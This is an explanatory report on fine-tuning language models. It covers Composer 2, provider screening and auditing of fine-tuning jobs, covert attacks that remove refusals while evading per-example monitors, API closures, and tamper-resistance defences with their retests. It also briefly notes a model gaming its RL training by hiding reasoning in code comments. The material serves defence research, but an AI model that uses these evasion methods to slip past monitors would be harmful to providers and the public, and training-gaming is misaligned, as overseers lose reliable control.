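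*Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* reports mixed results from the software company TensorZero's tests of the method on data extraction, programming and customer service. At $100 per hour of training, the method was 100 to 700 times as expensive as supervised fine-tuning. Even customers with a suitable grader could not count on a large improvement.

### An open model rebuilt for programming

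The most ambitious case is Composer 2, which the programming software company Cursor released in March 2026. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for each token.

Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on a large dataset, mostly of code, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks in an environment that closely copied Cursor's own product. The model could search and edit files, run commands and search the web, and its rewards depended on whether the code worked and how well it was written. Both stages changed the model's own weights instead of training a LoRA add-on.

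| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (starting model) | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% |

On CursorBench, the training took an open model from far behind the leading closed models of the time to a score between two of them. But CursorBench is Cursor's own benchmark, drawn from its engineers' work and run with the same tools the model used in training. The improvement on SWE-bench Multilingual is much smaller, and it almost disappears if the baseline is the 73.0% that Kimi K2.5's developer reported. Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, is better evidence of a general improvement in programming. Composer 2 gained 14.4 points on it in Cursor's tests, and its score is 10.9 points above the 50.8% that Kimi's developer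 reported.

Cursor does not state how much computing the project used, but the operation was large. The reinforcement learning stage used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four, and each cluster that ran the practice tasks could manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines. Composer 2 therefore shows what a well-funded company can add to a downloaded model, but not what an individual could do with a rented GPU.

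### Unlocking, sharpening and teaching

Fine-tuning can improve a model's answers in several ways. Unlocking restores a skill that some prompt would already bring out, as with the password-locked models. Sharpening makes the model more reliable at tasks it already solves some of the time. Teaching lets it solve tasks it could not solve before, however many times it tried. All of these raise the average score, so a higher average alone doesn't show which of them occurred.

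Giving the model several attempts at each problem can help. If a model has probability pᵢ of solving problem *i* in one attempt, then over *n* problems

average score = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ

best-of-K score = (1/n) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ]

where the best-of-K score is the share of problems that the model is expected to solve at least once in K attempts. Suppose a model solves half the problems 10% of the time and never solves the others. Its average score is 5%, and its best-of-32 score is about 48%. Sharpening that raises the 10% to 60% lifts the average to 30% but the best-of-32 score only to 50%. If training instead enables the model to solve the other half 10% of the time, the average is only 10%, but the best-of-32 score is about 97%.

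Several studies have found that reinforcement training mainly makes a model more consistent, raising its average score while its best-of-K score (the best result from K attempts) stays flat. Cursor reports that both scores rose during Composer 2's reinforcement training, and infers that the model had become able to reach more correct solutions. This is good evidence that the training did more than make the model consistent on problems it could already solve often, but weaker evidence that it taught completely new skills. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only about a 3% chance of solving it in 32, so best-of-32 scores would look much the same whether training taught a new skill or made a very rare success common.

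Cursor's first stage, further training on code, is more likely to have added knowledge. In a smaller experiment, the company gave versions of a Qwen model three amounts of this training, then identical reinforcement training. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards during reinforcement training. Minerva's results fit the same pattern, since scientific papers supplied material that the base model had seen little of or only in damaged form. Text-cleaning programs often strip out mathematical symbols, but Minerva's developers kept them.

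A third party can recover a skill suppressed at release by fine-tuning on between one and a few hundred good examples. Teaching a model substantial new skills has taken much larger datasets and far more computing. A single project can do both, as OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss for misuse did.

### What limits teaching

Teaching a model a skill requires examples of it. *Training Data for Coding Assistants* calls building such datasets a bottleneck in fine-tuning models for software engineering, and describes how researchers at Stanford, Princeton and Alibaba generate examples of bug fixes automatically. A stronger model can also supply the examples. Davidson and colleagues cite Orca, a 13-billion-weight model that roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests after training on answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its fine-tuning used about 2.5% as much computation as its original training. This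 method can't improve the strongest models, which have no stronger model to learn from. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning open models on a safeguarded frontier model's harmless-looking outputs closed about 40% of the gap between them and an unrestricted frontier model in a hazardous field.

Reinforcement training requires tasks that can be graded reliably. Programming suits it unusually well because a computer can check an answer by running the code. Davidson and colleagues describe models that improved by training on their own verified solutions to programming puzzles, using about 0.04% as much computation as the original training. They note that this method is limited to coding because it checks solutions by running them. Where checking an answer requires a physical experiment, each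 attempt takes far more time and money. OpenAI warns customers against tasks that a model can get right by guessing, because the training then rewards faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

The cost of computing depends on the size of the base model and the amount of training. Larger models cost more to train but often learn more from it. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. Cosine's early experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, with more than 100 million tokens in some runs. The model's limited intelligence held them back, and the small amount of text it could process at once held them back even more. The company made its breakthrough when OpenAI let it train a model that could handle much longer inputs.

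Training for one skill can also damage others. During Composer 2's reinforcement training, Cursor saw the model begin to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to ignore every tool except the command line. The company sometimes added rewards to correct such behaviour. It published results only for programming, so the effect on the model's other abilities is unclear. Pullen expected that training all of a model's weights on a much larger dataset would help it reconcile specialised material with what it had already learned. Someone who wants a model for a single harmful purpose may not mind losing other skills, unless the task depends on general reasoning or on knowledge from other fields.

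The base model's ability is the limit most likely to ease without any effort by the third party. Pullen wrote that Cosine could move its dataset to any new model and immediately benefit from that model's greater ability. Anyone who has built a dataset for an open-weight model can do the same, since each stronger release is a better starting point for the same training.

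## 2023 to 2026: fine-tuning of closed models is screened, then restricted

The provider of a fine-tuning service keeps control of the model, so it can intervene at any point from the data upload to the customer's last request. OpenAI's checks were limited in 2023, and its screening let through the datasets that removed refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Providers have since added more checks, and several now offer fewer models for fine-tuning.

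### What each check can see

Providers screen the training data first, and this is the cheapest check because they have not yet spent anything on the job. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's service rejects a dataset if too many of its examples violate the company's usage policies. This catches openly harmful data, but the screen judges each example separately, so it cannot predict what a model will learn from all of them together.

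Moderation screening can also flag the wrong text. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran eight datasets designed for misuse through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. The most flags were on text from HelpSteer, a public collection of ordinary questions and answers that two of the datasets reused. One flagged passage was a reflection on death. In a dataset where 1% of the examples were hostile, the tool flagged some harmless examples and missed all the hostile ones.

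After training, the provider can test the model by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it answers. This can reveal damage that isn't visible in the data, including refusals lost by accident after harmless training. But the test covers only the requests the provider thinks to send. Several of the models Egler and colleagues studied looked fairly safe on 330 standard harmful requests, because they misbehaved only when addressed in a particular way that the attacker knew. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that a customer who checks only that the model does its new job well learns even less, because a model can do the job and still have lost its refusals.

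Once the model is in use, a separate program can check each request and response and block the harmful ones. Fine-tuning the model doesn't change this filter, so it works however the model lost its refusals. But it misses harmful exchanges that look innocent, because it can only block what it recognises as harmful in the text.

Providers can also vet customers in advance or ban them afterwards. A provider knows who pays for an account but not what that person intends, and it can ban someone only after another check has detected something. If one company resells a model to many people, the provider may not know which of them sent a request. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a partial remedy from November 2026: resellers can attach an anonymous label for each end user, which lets Google trace a violation to one person instead of acting against the reseller's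 whole project.

Researchers got past the checks that providers used in 2024 and early 2025. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions 99% of the time without the standard defences detecting it. In *Illusory Safety*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers tune. They described the attack as primitive and said a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped it, so part of the problem was that providers were not using a defence they already had.

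### Patterns that no single example shows

Davies and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, argue that some attacks would succeed even if every provider used such filters well. Their target is any defence that examines one training example, or one exchange with the finished model, at a time. Such a check gives each example *x* a score s(x), and its verdict on a dataset depends only on the scores

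s(x₁), s(x₂), … s(xₙ)

The check scores each training example separately, so it misses a harmful dataset if every example is one that an honest customer might send. The harm in such a dataset comes from how the examples relate to one another. Making the check stricter doesn't help, because it then blocks honest customers as well.

The argument requires that such datasets exist, which Davies and colleagues derive from two features of ordinary use. Providers have to allow some legitimate requests that contain harmful text, such as requests to translate it, and a model can answer the same harmless question in many acceptable ways. The team then tested the idea on OpenAI's service. Their models answered forbidden multiple-choice questions without setting off OpenAI's checks or a stricter monitor the team had built, even though that monitor caught earlier attacks.

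Each answer in these tests leaked little information, because picking one of four options conveys at most two bits and the person asking must already have written the options. Extracting long instructions this way would take far more work. But the tests do show that a provider can't catch every attack by improving checks on single examples. The alternative is to check many examples together, which Davies and colleagues expect to be difficult because training sets are large and an attacker can mix requests in with many unrelated ones.

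### Auditing the whole job

Egler and colleagues addressed that problem by giving the work to an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and decide its own next step. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, with no special training. It could read the training data line by line, get a summary of the whole dataset from another model, and ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question. It could also run the standard test of 330 harmful requests, adapt that test to patterns it found in the data, and write short programs. At the end of each audit, it scored the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10.

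The team tried this on 13 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight came from published attacks that evade basic checks. The other five came from harmless data chosen to be confusing, such as text in Kashmiri, a language models have had little training in. The auditor examined each model 20 times with each set of tools, for 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs per set.

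The provider has to choose a score at which it blocks a job. The detection rate is the share of attack audits that reach that score, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless audits that do.

| What the auditor could use | Detection with no false positives | Detection with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Original and tuned models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard test of 330 requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
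| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus the adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Training data and both models, with ten audits reviewed by a further agent | 49.4% | 50.7% |

Questioning the models without seeing the fine-tuning data was almost useless, because the auditor didn't know what to ask. When it could read the data, it often worked out how the attacker planned to prompt the model, then confirmed this by trying it. With all its tools and a 1% false positive rate, it caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time.

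More tools did not always give better results. An auditor that searches harder also finds more wrong with harmless jobs, which is why the full set of tools did so badly when the team allowed no false positives. Some of these alarms were reasonable, since the model trained on Kashmiri did sometimes fail to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not much use. Others were mistakes, such as the high scores the auditor gave a model trained on protein data because it mistook the data for false medical information.

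Repeating the audit improved detection more reliably. In the last row of the table, the reviewing agent read ten separate audits and could investigate further before giving a final score. This raised detection with no false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%, using only the data and the two models.

One false positive in a hundred sounds low, but most customers are honest. If a share π of all jobs is malicious, and the auditor has detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*, then the share of blocked jobs that really are malicious is

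πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

If one job in a thousand were malicious, a provider with a detection rate (*d*) of 56.2% and a false-positive rate (*f*) of 1% would block about 18 honest customers for each attacker it stopped. Only about 5% of blocked jobs would be malicious. The provider would need people to review the alarms, or a much lower false-positive rate. The 1% figure is also uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, all on the same five datasets.

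An attacker may also try more than once. If each attempt has a 56.2% chance of detection and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.562³, or about 82%. Bans and identity checks are therefore more important than they look on their own, because they limit how many attempts a person gets. However, Egler and colleagues tested only attacks that already evade simpler checks, so a provider that used the auditor alongside those checks would stop more than 56% of all malicious jobs.

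Cost is a minor obstacle. An audit using the data and the two models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average. Ten audits would cost around 8% of that, plus the cost of the reviewing agent. The quality of the auditor matters more. With the same tools and a 1% false-positive rate, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%, while the open-weight Qwen 2.5 72B failed to bring out the hidden behaviour.

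Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers could still often evade their auditor, which needs more work before a provider could rely on it. They failed to distract it with irrelevant training examples, but think a more skilled attacker might succeed, or might write training data that manipulates the auditor. They suggest that access to a model's internal workings would improve detection, since their auditor had access only to what the models wrote. *CANARY* (2026) proposes a method of this kind, which looks for signs of harmful training in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, on the grounds that these change before any harmful text appears. A provider can inspect these states because it holds the model's weights.

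### Protecting the model before and after training

Other researchers try to limit the damage that a customer's training does. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* describes a method that prepares the original model once, before any customer trains it, so that later training should disturb its refusals less. The provider doesn't need to see the customer's data, and customers notice no difference in the service. The paper favours this approach because repair is difficult. A provider that discovers a problem after training may not know which examples caused it, how they changed the model, or whether the customer will train it again.

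*SLDR* (2026) tries to restore the tuned model's refusals anyway. It assumes that the provider keeps its own collection of harmful requests paired with safe answers, and uses that collection to restore selected layers of the model. It is hard to do this without erasing what the model learned from the customer's fine-tuning.

Defences of this type can fail as training continues. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that some earlier ones failed by the fifth pass through a mixture of ordinary and harmful examples, while its own method held for 50 passes. The method's designers ran this comparison, and an attacker who knew about the defence might choose different data. On a service, though, the provider controls how long training lasts, so a safeguard that survives only limited training is more useful there than on downloaded weights.

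### What customers can still tune

In August 2024, OpenAI opened GPT-4o, then its flagship, to fine-tuning by customers. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared the fine-tuning that leading companies allowed. Google still let customers tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model the institute assessed as the company's best. OpenAI offered versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini when its best model was GPT-5, and Anthropic offered only Claude 3 Haiku when its best was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of models has since narrowed further.

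| Maker | Newest text model customers can tune, late 2026 | A newer model from the same maker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 (April 2025), for active existing customers only | GPT-6.1 Sol | two generations, more than a year |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | Gemini 4 Neon (November 2026) | one generation, 11 weeks |
| Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock | no documented model; previously Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Claude 3 Haiku was about 32 months older |
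| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | not established | unclear |

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning in stages. On 7 May 2026, it told developers that organisations which had never fine-tuned a model on the platform could no longer start. From 2 July, it also excluded customers who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027, and on 14 January OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, including all tuned versions. A version of GPT-4.1 trained just before the cutoff would therefore run for little more than a week on the standard service, though OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for longer.

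OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the decision. Customers guessed at the reasons in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum. One supposed that OpenAI was short of computing power, and another had taken the retirement date for o4-mini as the first sign that fine-tuning would end. OpenAI has also made no statement connecting the closure with safety, although it does close a route to removing refusals.

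Anthropic never offered much fine-tuning. It made Claude 3 Haiku, its smallest Claude 3 model, available for tuning through Bedrock, the service on which Amazon's cloud division AWS hosts models from many companies. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives 10 March 2026 as the date the model entered "Legacy" status, which bars new fine-tuning jobs, and 10 September as the date it was retired in Oregon, the only region where customers could tune it. The June 2026 version of AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed no other Claude model.

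The same list included seven of Meta's open-weight Llama models, and by the end of September AWS had stopped new training on all of those too. That left only Amazon's own models, and the newest text model among them is Nova 2 Lite. The list gives no release dates, so it doesn't show how far Nova 2 Lite trails Amazon's best model.

Google, by contrast, has extended fine-tuning to newer models, but only in its smaller and cheaper Flash line. In spring 2026, a customer with a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in a commercial product posted on Google's forum under the title *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*. The customer asked what to do when that model shut down in June, since no newer Gemini could be tuned. Google made tuning of three Gemini 3 models generally available on 19 October and added Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Since September it has also offered a preview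 of reinforcement fine-tuning in its web console. Google announced four Gemini 4 models between October and November, and its long lists of their features did not include fine-tuning.

An attacker who defeats the checks gains less because these models are older, and removing refusals from GPT-4.1 does not give anyone the abilities of GPT-6.1 Sol.

Meanwhile, companies have begun to release some withheld capabilities to customers they approve. Only organisations on Google's approved list can use its version of Gemini 3.8 Flash with extra training for cybersecurity, or its more permissive versions of Gemini 4 models for defensive security work. Anthropic runs a similar scheme on Google's platform that lets verified organisations use Claude Opus 5 and three other models without the default restrictions on dual-use security tasks. A security company that might once have tried to fine-tune a model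 to stop refusing requests can apply for access instead. The provider decides who qualifies and can withdraw access.

### Open models tuned for hire

Customers who want to train a strong recent model on private data now have to rely mostly on open-weight models, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. They no longer need to own the hardware. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* explains how customers can tune models such as Llama 3.1 on Google's machines, either by changing all the weights or by using LoRA. The same service can train a small model on a larger one's answers. Thinking Machines Lab, where Schulman worked when he and Egler designed their auditor, runs a training platform called Tinker. Some hosted services let customers download the tuned weights.

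Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated in July 2026, covers the model weights the company makes available and any modified versions. It forbids using them to develop weapons capable of mass casualties, attack critical infrastructure or write malicious code, or removing a model's safeguards for such purposes. Customers are responsible for what other people do with the model through their products. Anyone who uses the models through Tinker must also accept the platform's terms of service.

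How far a company can enforce such rules depends on where the model is. While a job runs on the company's own machines, the company can make the same checks as OpenAI or Google. Once a customer has downloaded the weights, the company can only ban the customer from future jobs or sue for breach of contract. It must first learn of the breach, and by then the model may have reached people the company has no dealings with.

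Even perfect screening by a hosted service would not stop an attacker from downloading the same open model and training it elsewhere. For a small model, that takes one rented chip and some technical skill, so screening mainly stops people who lack the skill. For a model with a trillion weights, such as Kimi K2.5, the equipment is far harder to get, so refusal by the hosted services would stop many more people.

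## From 2024: training open models to resist later fine-tuning

Once a developer has published a model's weights, any resistance to fine-tuning has to be in the weights themselves. In *Self-Destructing Models*, which first appeared in 2022, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed a method meant to make a model hard to retrain for harmful purposes while keeping it easy to retrain for useful ones. Such a defence doesn't have to hold forever, because an attacker who has to spend a large fraction of the original training cost could train an unprotected model instead, as Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

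In Henderson and colleagues' method, the developer simulates someone fine-tuning the model on the harmful task while preparing it, measures how well the fine-tuning worked, and adjusts the starting weights to make it less effective. The researchers tried this on BERT-style models, which are far smaller than current chat models. In 2024, two groups published defences for chat models.

### Replacing harmful content with noise

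Rosati, Wehner and colleagues called their defence representation noising, or RepNoise. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model on harmful questions and answers so that its hidden states at each layer resembled random noise. This is meant to remove the information a later attacker would need to produce harmful answers, whereas ordinary refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins.

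*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that Rosati's team fine-tuned the defended model on up to 10,000 harmful examples, and that the model still refused over 90% of the test questions. This reported result was far better than any from 2023, when ten harmful examples were enough to make the same Llama model answer half of a set of harmful requests. Rosati's team acknowledged that an attacker could break the defence with a high learning rate, which makes each change to the weights larger. They considered only fine-tuning, not other ways of editing the weights.

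### How tamper-resistant training works

Tamirisa and colleagues returned to the idea of rehearsing the attack. They applied their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), mainly to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights. They aimed to keep knowledge of biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking out of the model even after an attacker fine-tuned it on those subjects. They measured this knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), whose 3,668 multiple-choice questions test expert knowledge close to the hazardous material but not the hazardous material itself. Random guessing scores 25%.

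The team first gave the model an ordinary safeguard by training it to turn text on the hazardous subject into random hidden states. In biosecurity, this reduced the model's score from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 61.6% on average. The second stage makes the safeguard harder to undo. It searches for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

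attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E is the average over simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked model still lacks the hazardous knowledge. L_retain is low when the model still does ordinary work well before any attack. The two λ values set how much each goal counts.

The search has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the team copies the current weights and simulates an attack by fine-tuning the copy for 64 steps. Each step adjusts the weights once after processing a batch of examples. At intervals, the team calculates L_TR on hazardous-subject text reserved for this purpose.

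In the outer loop, the team uses these measurements to change the original weights. Working out exactly how each starting weight affects the result of 64 steps of training would take too much computing. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a fixed shift, so that the attacked weights are θ′ = θ + Δ. They calculate which change would make the attacked copy more ignorant, and apply that change to the original:

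θ ← θ − η [ λ_TR · ∇L_TR(θ′) + λ_retain · ∇L_retain(θ) ]

The symbol ∇ is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and η is the size of the adjustment. The team then discards the attacked copy and repeats the process from the new θ, running 750 rounds in total.

Much depends on the choice of L_TR. Henderson and colleagues had simply tried to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried a version of this, the model learned to make the loss very high for the first few steps of an attack, after which it quickly fell. They had more success with entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is about the next token:

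H = − Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and *p*(*v*) is the probability the model gives it. Entropy is highest when the model gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is about 11.5. Training the attacked copy towards this maximum kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. In one real attack of 1,000 steps, the loss never fell below 7, roughly the loss of a model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.1%. The same attack overcame an earlier defence in under 20 steps.

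L_retain is meant to protect ordinary performance. It is the usual loss on harmless text plus a penalty for any change in the model's hidden states on that text.

### What TAR achieved and what it cost

The team attacked the finished models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long, and averaged the results.

| Hazardous field | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Best of four other defences after attack | General knowledge, undefended → TAR |
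|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

After the attacks, the other defences had lost most of their effect, while the TAR models still scored close to chance. The last column shows the model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, without the subjects related to each hazard, which fell by 10.6 points on average. The team could reduce this drop by giving L_TR less weight. One such version scored 62.5% on MMLU instead of 54.7%, but its biosecurity score after attack rose to 39.9%.

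Some attacks did much better than the average. The defence was less reliable against low-rank methods such as LoRA and against some learning rates the team had not simulated. An earlier version had also failed against a two-stage attack, which raised its biosecurity score to 58.7%. When the team added that attack to the inner loop, the score fell to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but it also means protection depends on which attacks the developer thought to simulate before release.

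TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. The team trained another version of the model to keep declining harmful requests after an attack, but attackers still succeeded about 64% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The score for conversation quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### The retests of December 2024

Qi, Wei and colleagues, from Princeton and Google, attacked the published RepNoise and TAR models again. The team included Henderson, who had proposed self-destructing models. They used the same kinds of attack as the original papers, so any difference in the results would come from the details of the attacks.

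Rosati's team had used one fixed order of training examples, which produced the same result every time. In their first test, Qi, Wei and colleagues kept the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the RepNoise model about as harmful as an undefended Llama 2-Chat. TAR had the same problem. An attacker needs only one successful run, because they can keep that version of the model and delete the others.

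The results also changed when the team ran the same training with a different program or slightly changed the training schedule. Slightly rewording the test prompts changed the results too, so some of the apparent protection had depended on the format of the questions. Qi, Wei and colleagues also found that knowledge supposedly removed from a model was often still there and easy to recover.

Tamirisa and colleagues investigated and found two mistakes in their own work. The software that shuffled their data had ignored the random seeds they chose, so their test attacks presented the examples only in orders already used in the inner loop. Hazardous material had also got into the supposedly harmless training data, which left the first published model open to attack through prompts alone. They trained new models and revised the paper. They had originally claimed resistance to attacks of up to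 5,000 steps. In the revised version, the protection is consistent for 500 steps, but by step 1,000 it varies from run to run.

Qi, Wei and colleagues think even a weak defence of this kind may be useful, since it may raise an attacker's costs. They ask researchers to claim only what they have tested, and compare this with the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can use that to judge whether the safe would stop the burglars they expect, which they couldn't do if it were described only as secure.

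### Models that break when misused

RepNoise and TAR are meant to stop harmful fine-tuning from working. Another group of defences, most of them published in 2025, lets the attack succeed but makes it ruin the model. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them.

Self-Degraded Defense (SDD) trains a model to respond to harmful requests with fluent but unrelated answers. An attacker has to train away this behavior, and SDD's designers expect that doing so will damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

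CTRAP simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning, then trains the resulting model to output only a fixed error message in ordinary conversation. The released model works normally, but harmful fine-tuning should push it towards outputting the error message.

A third method, SEAM, works on gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *g*_c the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. An attacker's small step of size η changes the ordinary loss L_c as follows:

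L_c(θ − η·gₕ) ≈ L_c(θ) − η · (gₕ · g_c)

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the ordinary loss goes up. SEAM therefore trains the model to make the gradients as opposed as possible, so that each step towards harmful answers also makes the model less competent. The approximation holds only for small steps close to the released weights. Further away, the gradients are different and may no longer oppose each other.

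Zloczower and colleagues examined 15 defences, all but three published since 2025, and argue that every one has a limit like this. Some keep a model's refusals stable under small changes to its weights or hidden states, some scramble the hidden states that harmful answers depend on, and some simulate a short attack. Others, like SDD and SEAM, tie harmful behaviour to ordinary ability. Each defence prepares the model for a limited range of changes, and the attacker can train until the weights are outside that range. The defender can't respond by training for longer, because they have to finish before the attacker starts.

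### Twenty-one models under nine attacks

Developers of these defences had tested them in different ways, so nobody could tell which worked best. In *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a team led from the University of Waterloo and the research organisation FAR.AI tested 21 open models against the same nine attacks. The models had up to 8 billion weights and included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Six of the attacks were harmful fine-tuning, two were harmless fine-tuning that might weaken refusals by accident, and one altered the model's hidden states as it ran.

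For each pairing of model and attack, the team ran an automated search through 40 sets of training choices. An attacker with the weights could do the same, and searching widely prevents a defence from looking strong only because the tester chose a poor setting. The team scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They then selected the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Without this limit, the search can find versions that answer everything but are too incompetent to be useful, such as one Qwen model whose MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

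Every model's harmfulness rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst results were between 0.86 and 0.90. Training only a LoRA add-on produced an average harmfulness of 0.81, compared with 0.82 for changing all the weights. Of the five defences, only TAR clearly helped in the worst case, lowering harmfulness by 0.12. But the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Failure to answer in the requested format accounted for 8 points of the difference, and wrong answers accounted for the rest.

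Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, using the settings each defence's designers recommended. SDD and three others left average harmfulness under attack within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two more cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the models were still harmful after an attack. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

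Some defences did work against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After the team tuned the Booster defence for this attack, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. An attacker with downloaded weights has no reason to stop at 64 steps, but the result matters for people who fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes on data that contains a little harmful text. It also matters for providers of fine-tuning services, who decide how long training lasts.

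TamperBench measured whether models refuse, not whether they lack dangerous knowledge, so it did not test TAR on keeping such knowledge out of models, which TAR had done best. It also provides little evidence about defences on large models. In a smaller trial, the team attacked undefended models of 32 and 70 billion weights and found them about as easy to modify as the 8-billion-weight versions.

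### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested their argument by changing only the length of the attack. They built six defences, including SDD and CTRAP, into each of four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. Each run passed through the data three times and took 3,375 steps. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness on the same 0-to-1 scale and general ability on 600 questions.

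In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. This count slightly overstates how badly the defences did, since the smallest rise was only 0.022, but the average rise was 0.372. In most runs, harmfulness went up during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference after three passes. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528.

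One defence, VAA, trains refusals to survive small changes in the weights, concentrating on the kinds of request the model handles worst. It held on one model, the 7-billion-weight Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But the defended Zephyr was much less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 on the general questions against 0.664 for the undefended model.

In some other runs, the attacker got a harmful but weaker model. Qwen3 protected with VAA ended with a harmfulness of 0.241, while its general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. That is close to what designers of self-destructing models want, although VAA isn't a self-destruct method. CTRAP is, but Zephyr protected with it lost less ability, falling only from 0.574 to 0.501, while its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

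The team ran each combination once and used one dataset, so small differences between defences may be due to chance. They also did not test RepNoise, TAR or SEAM. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss, because they did not tailor their attack to any particular defence and simply kept fine-tuning.

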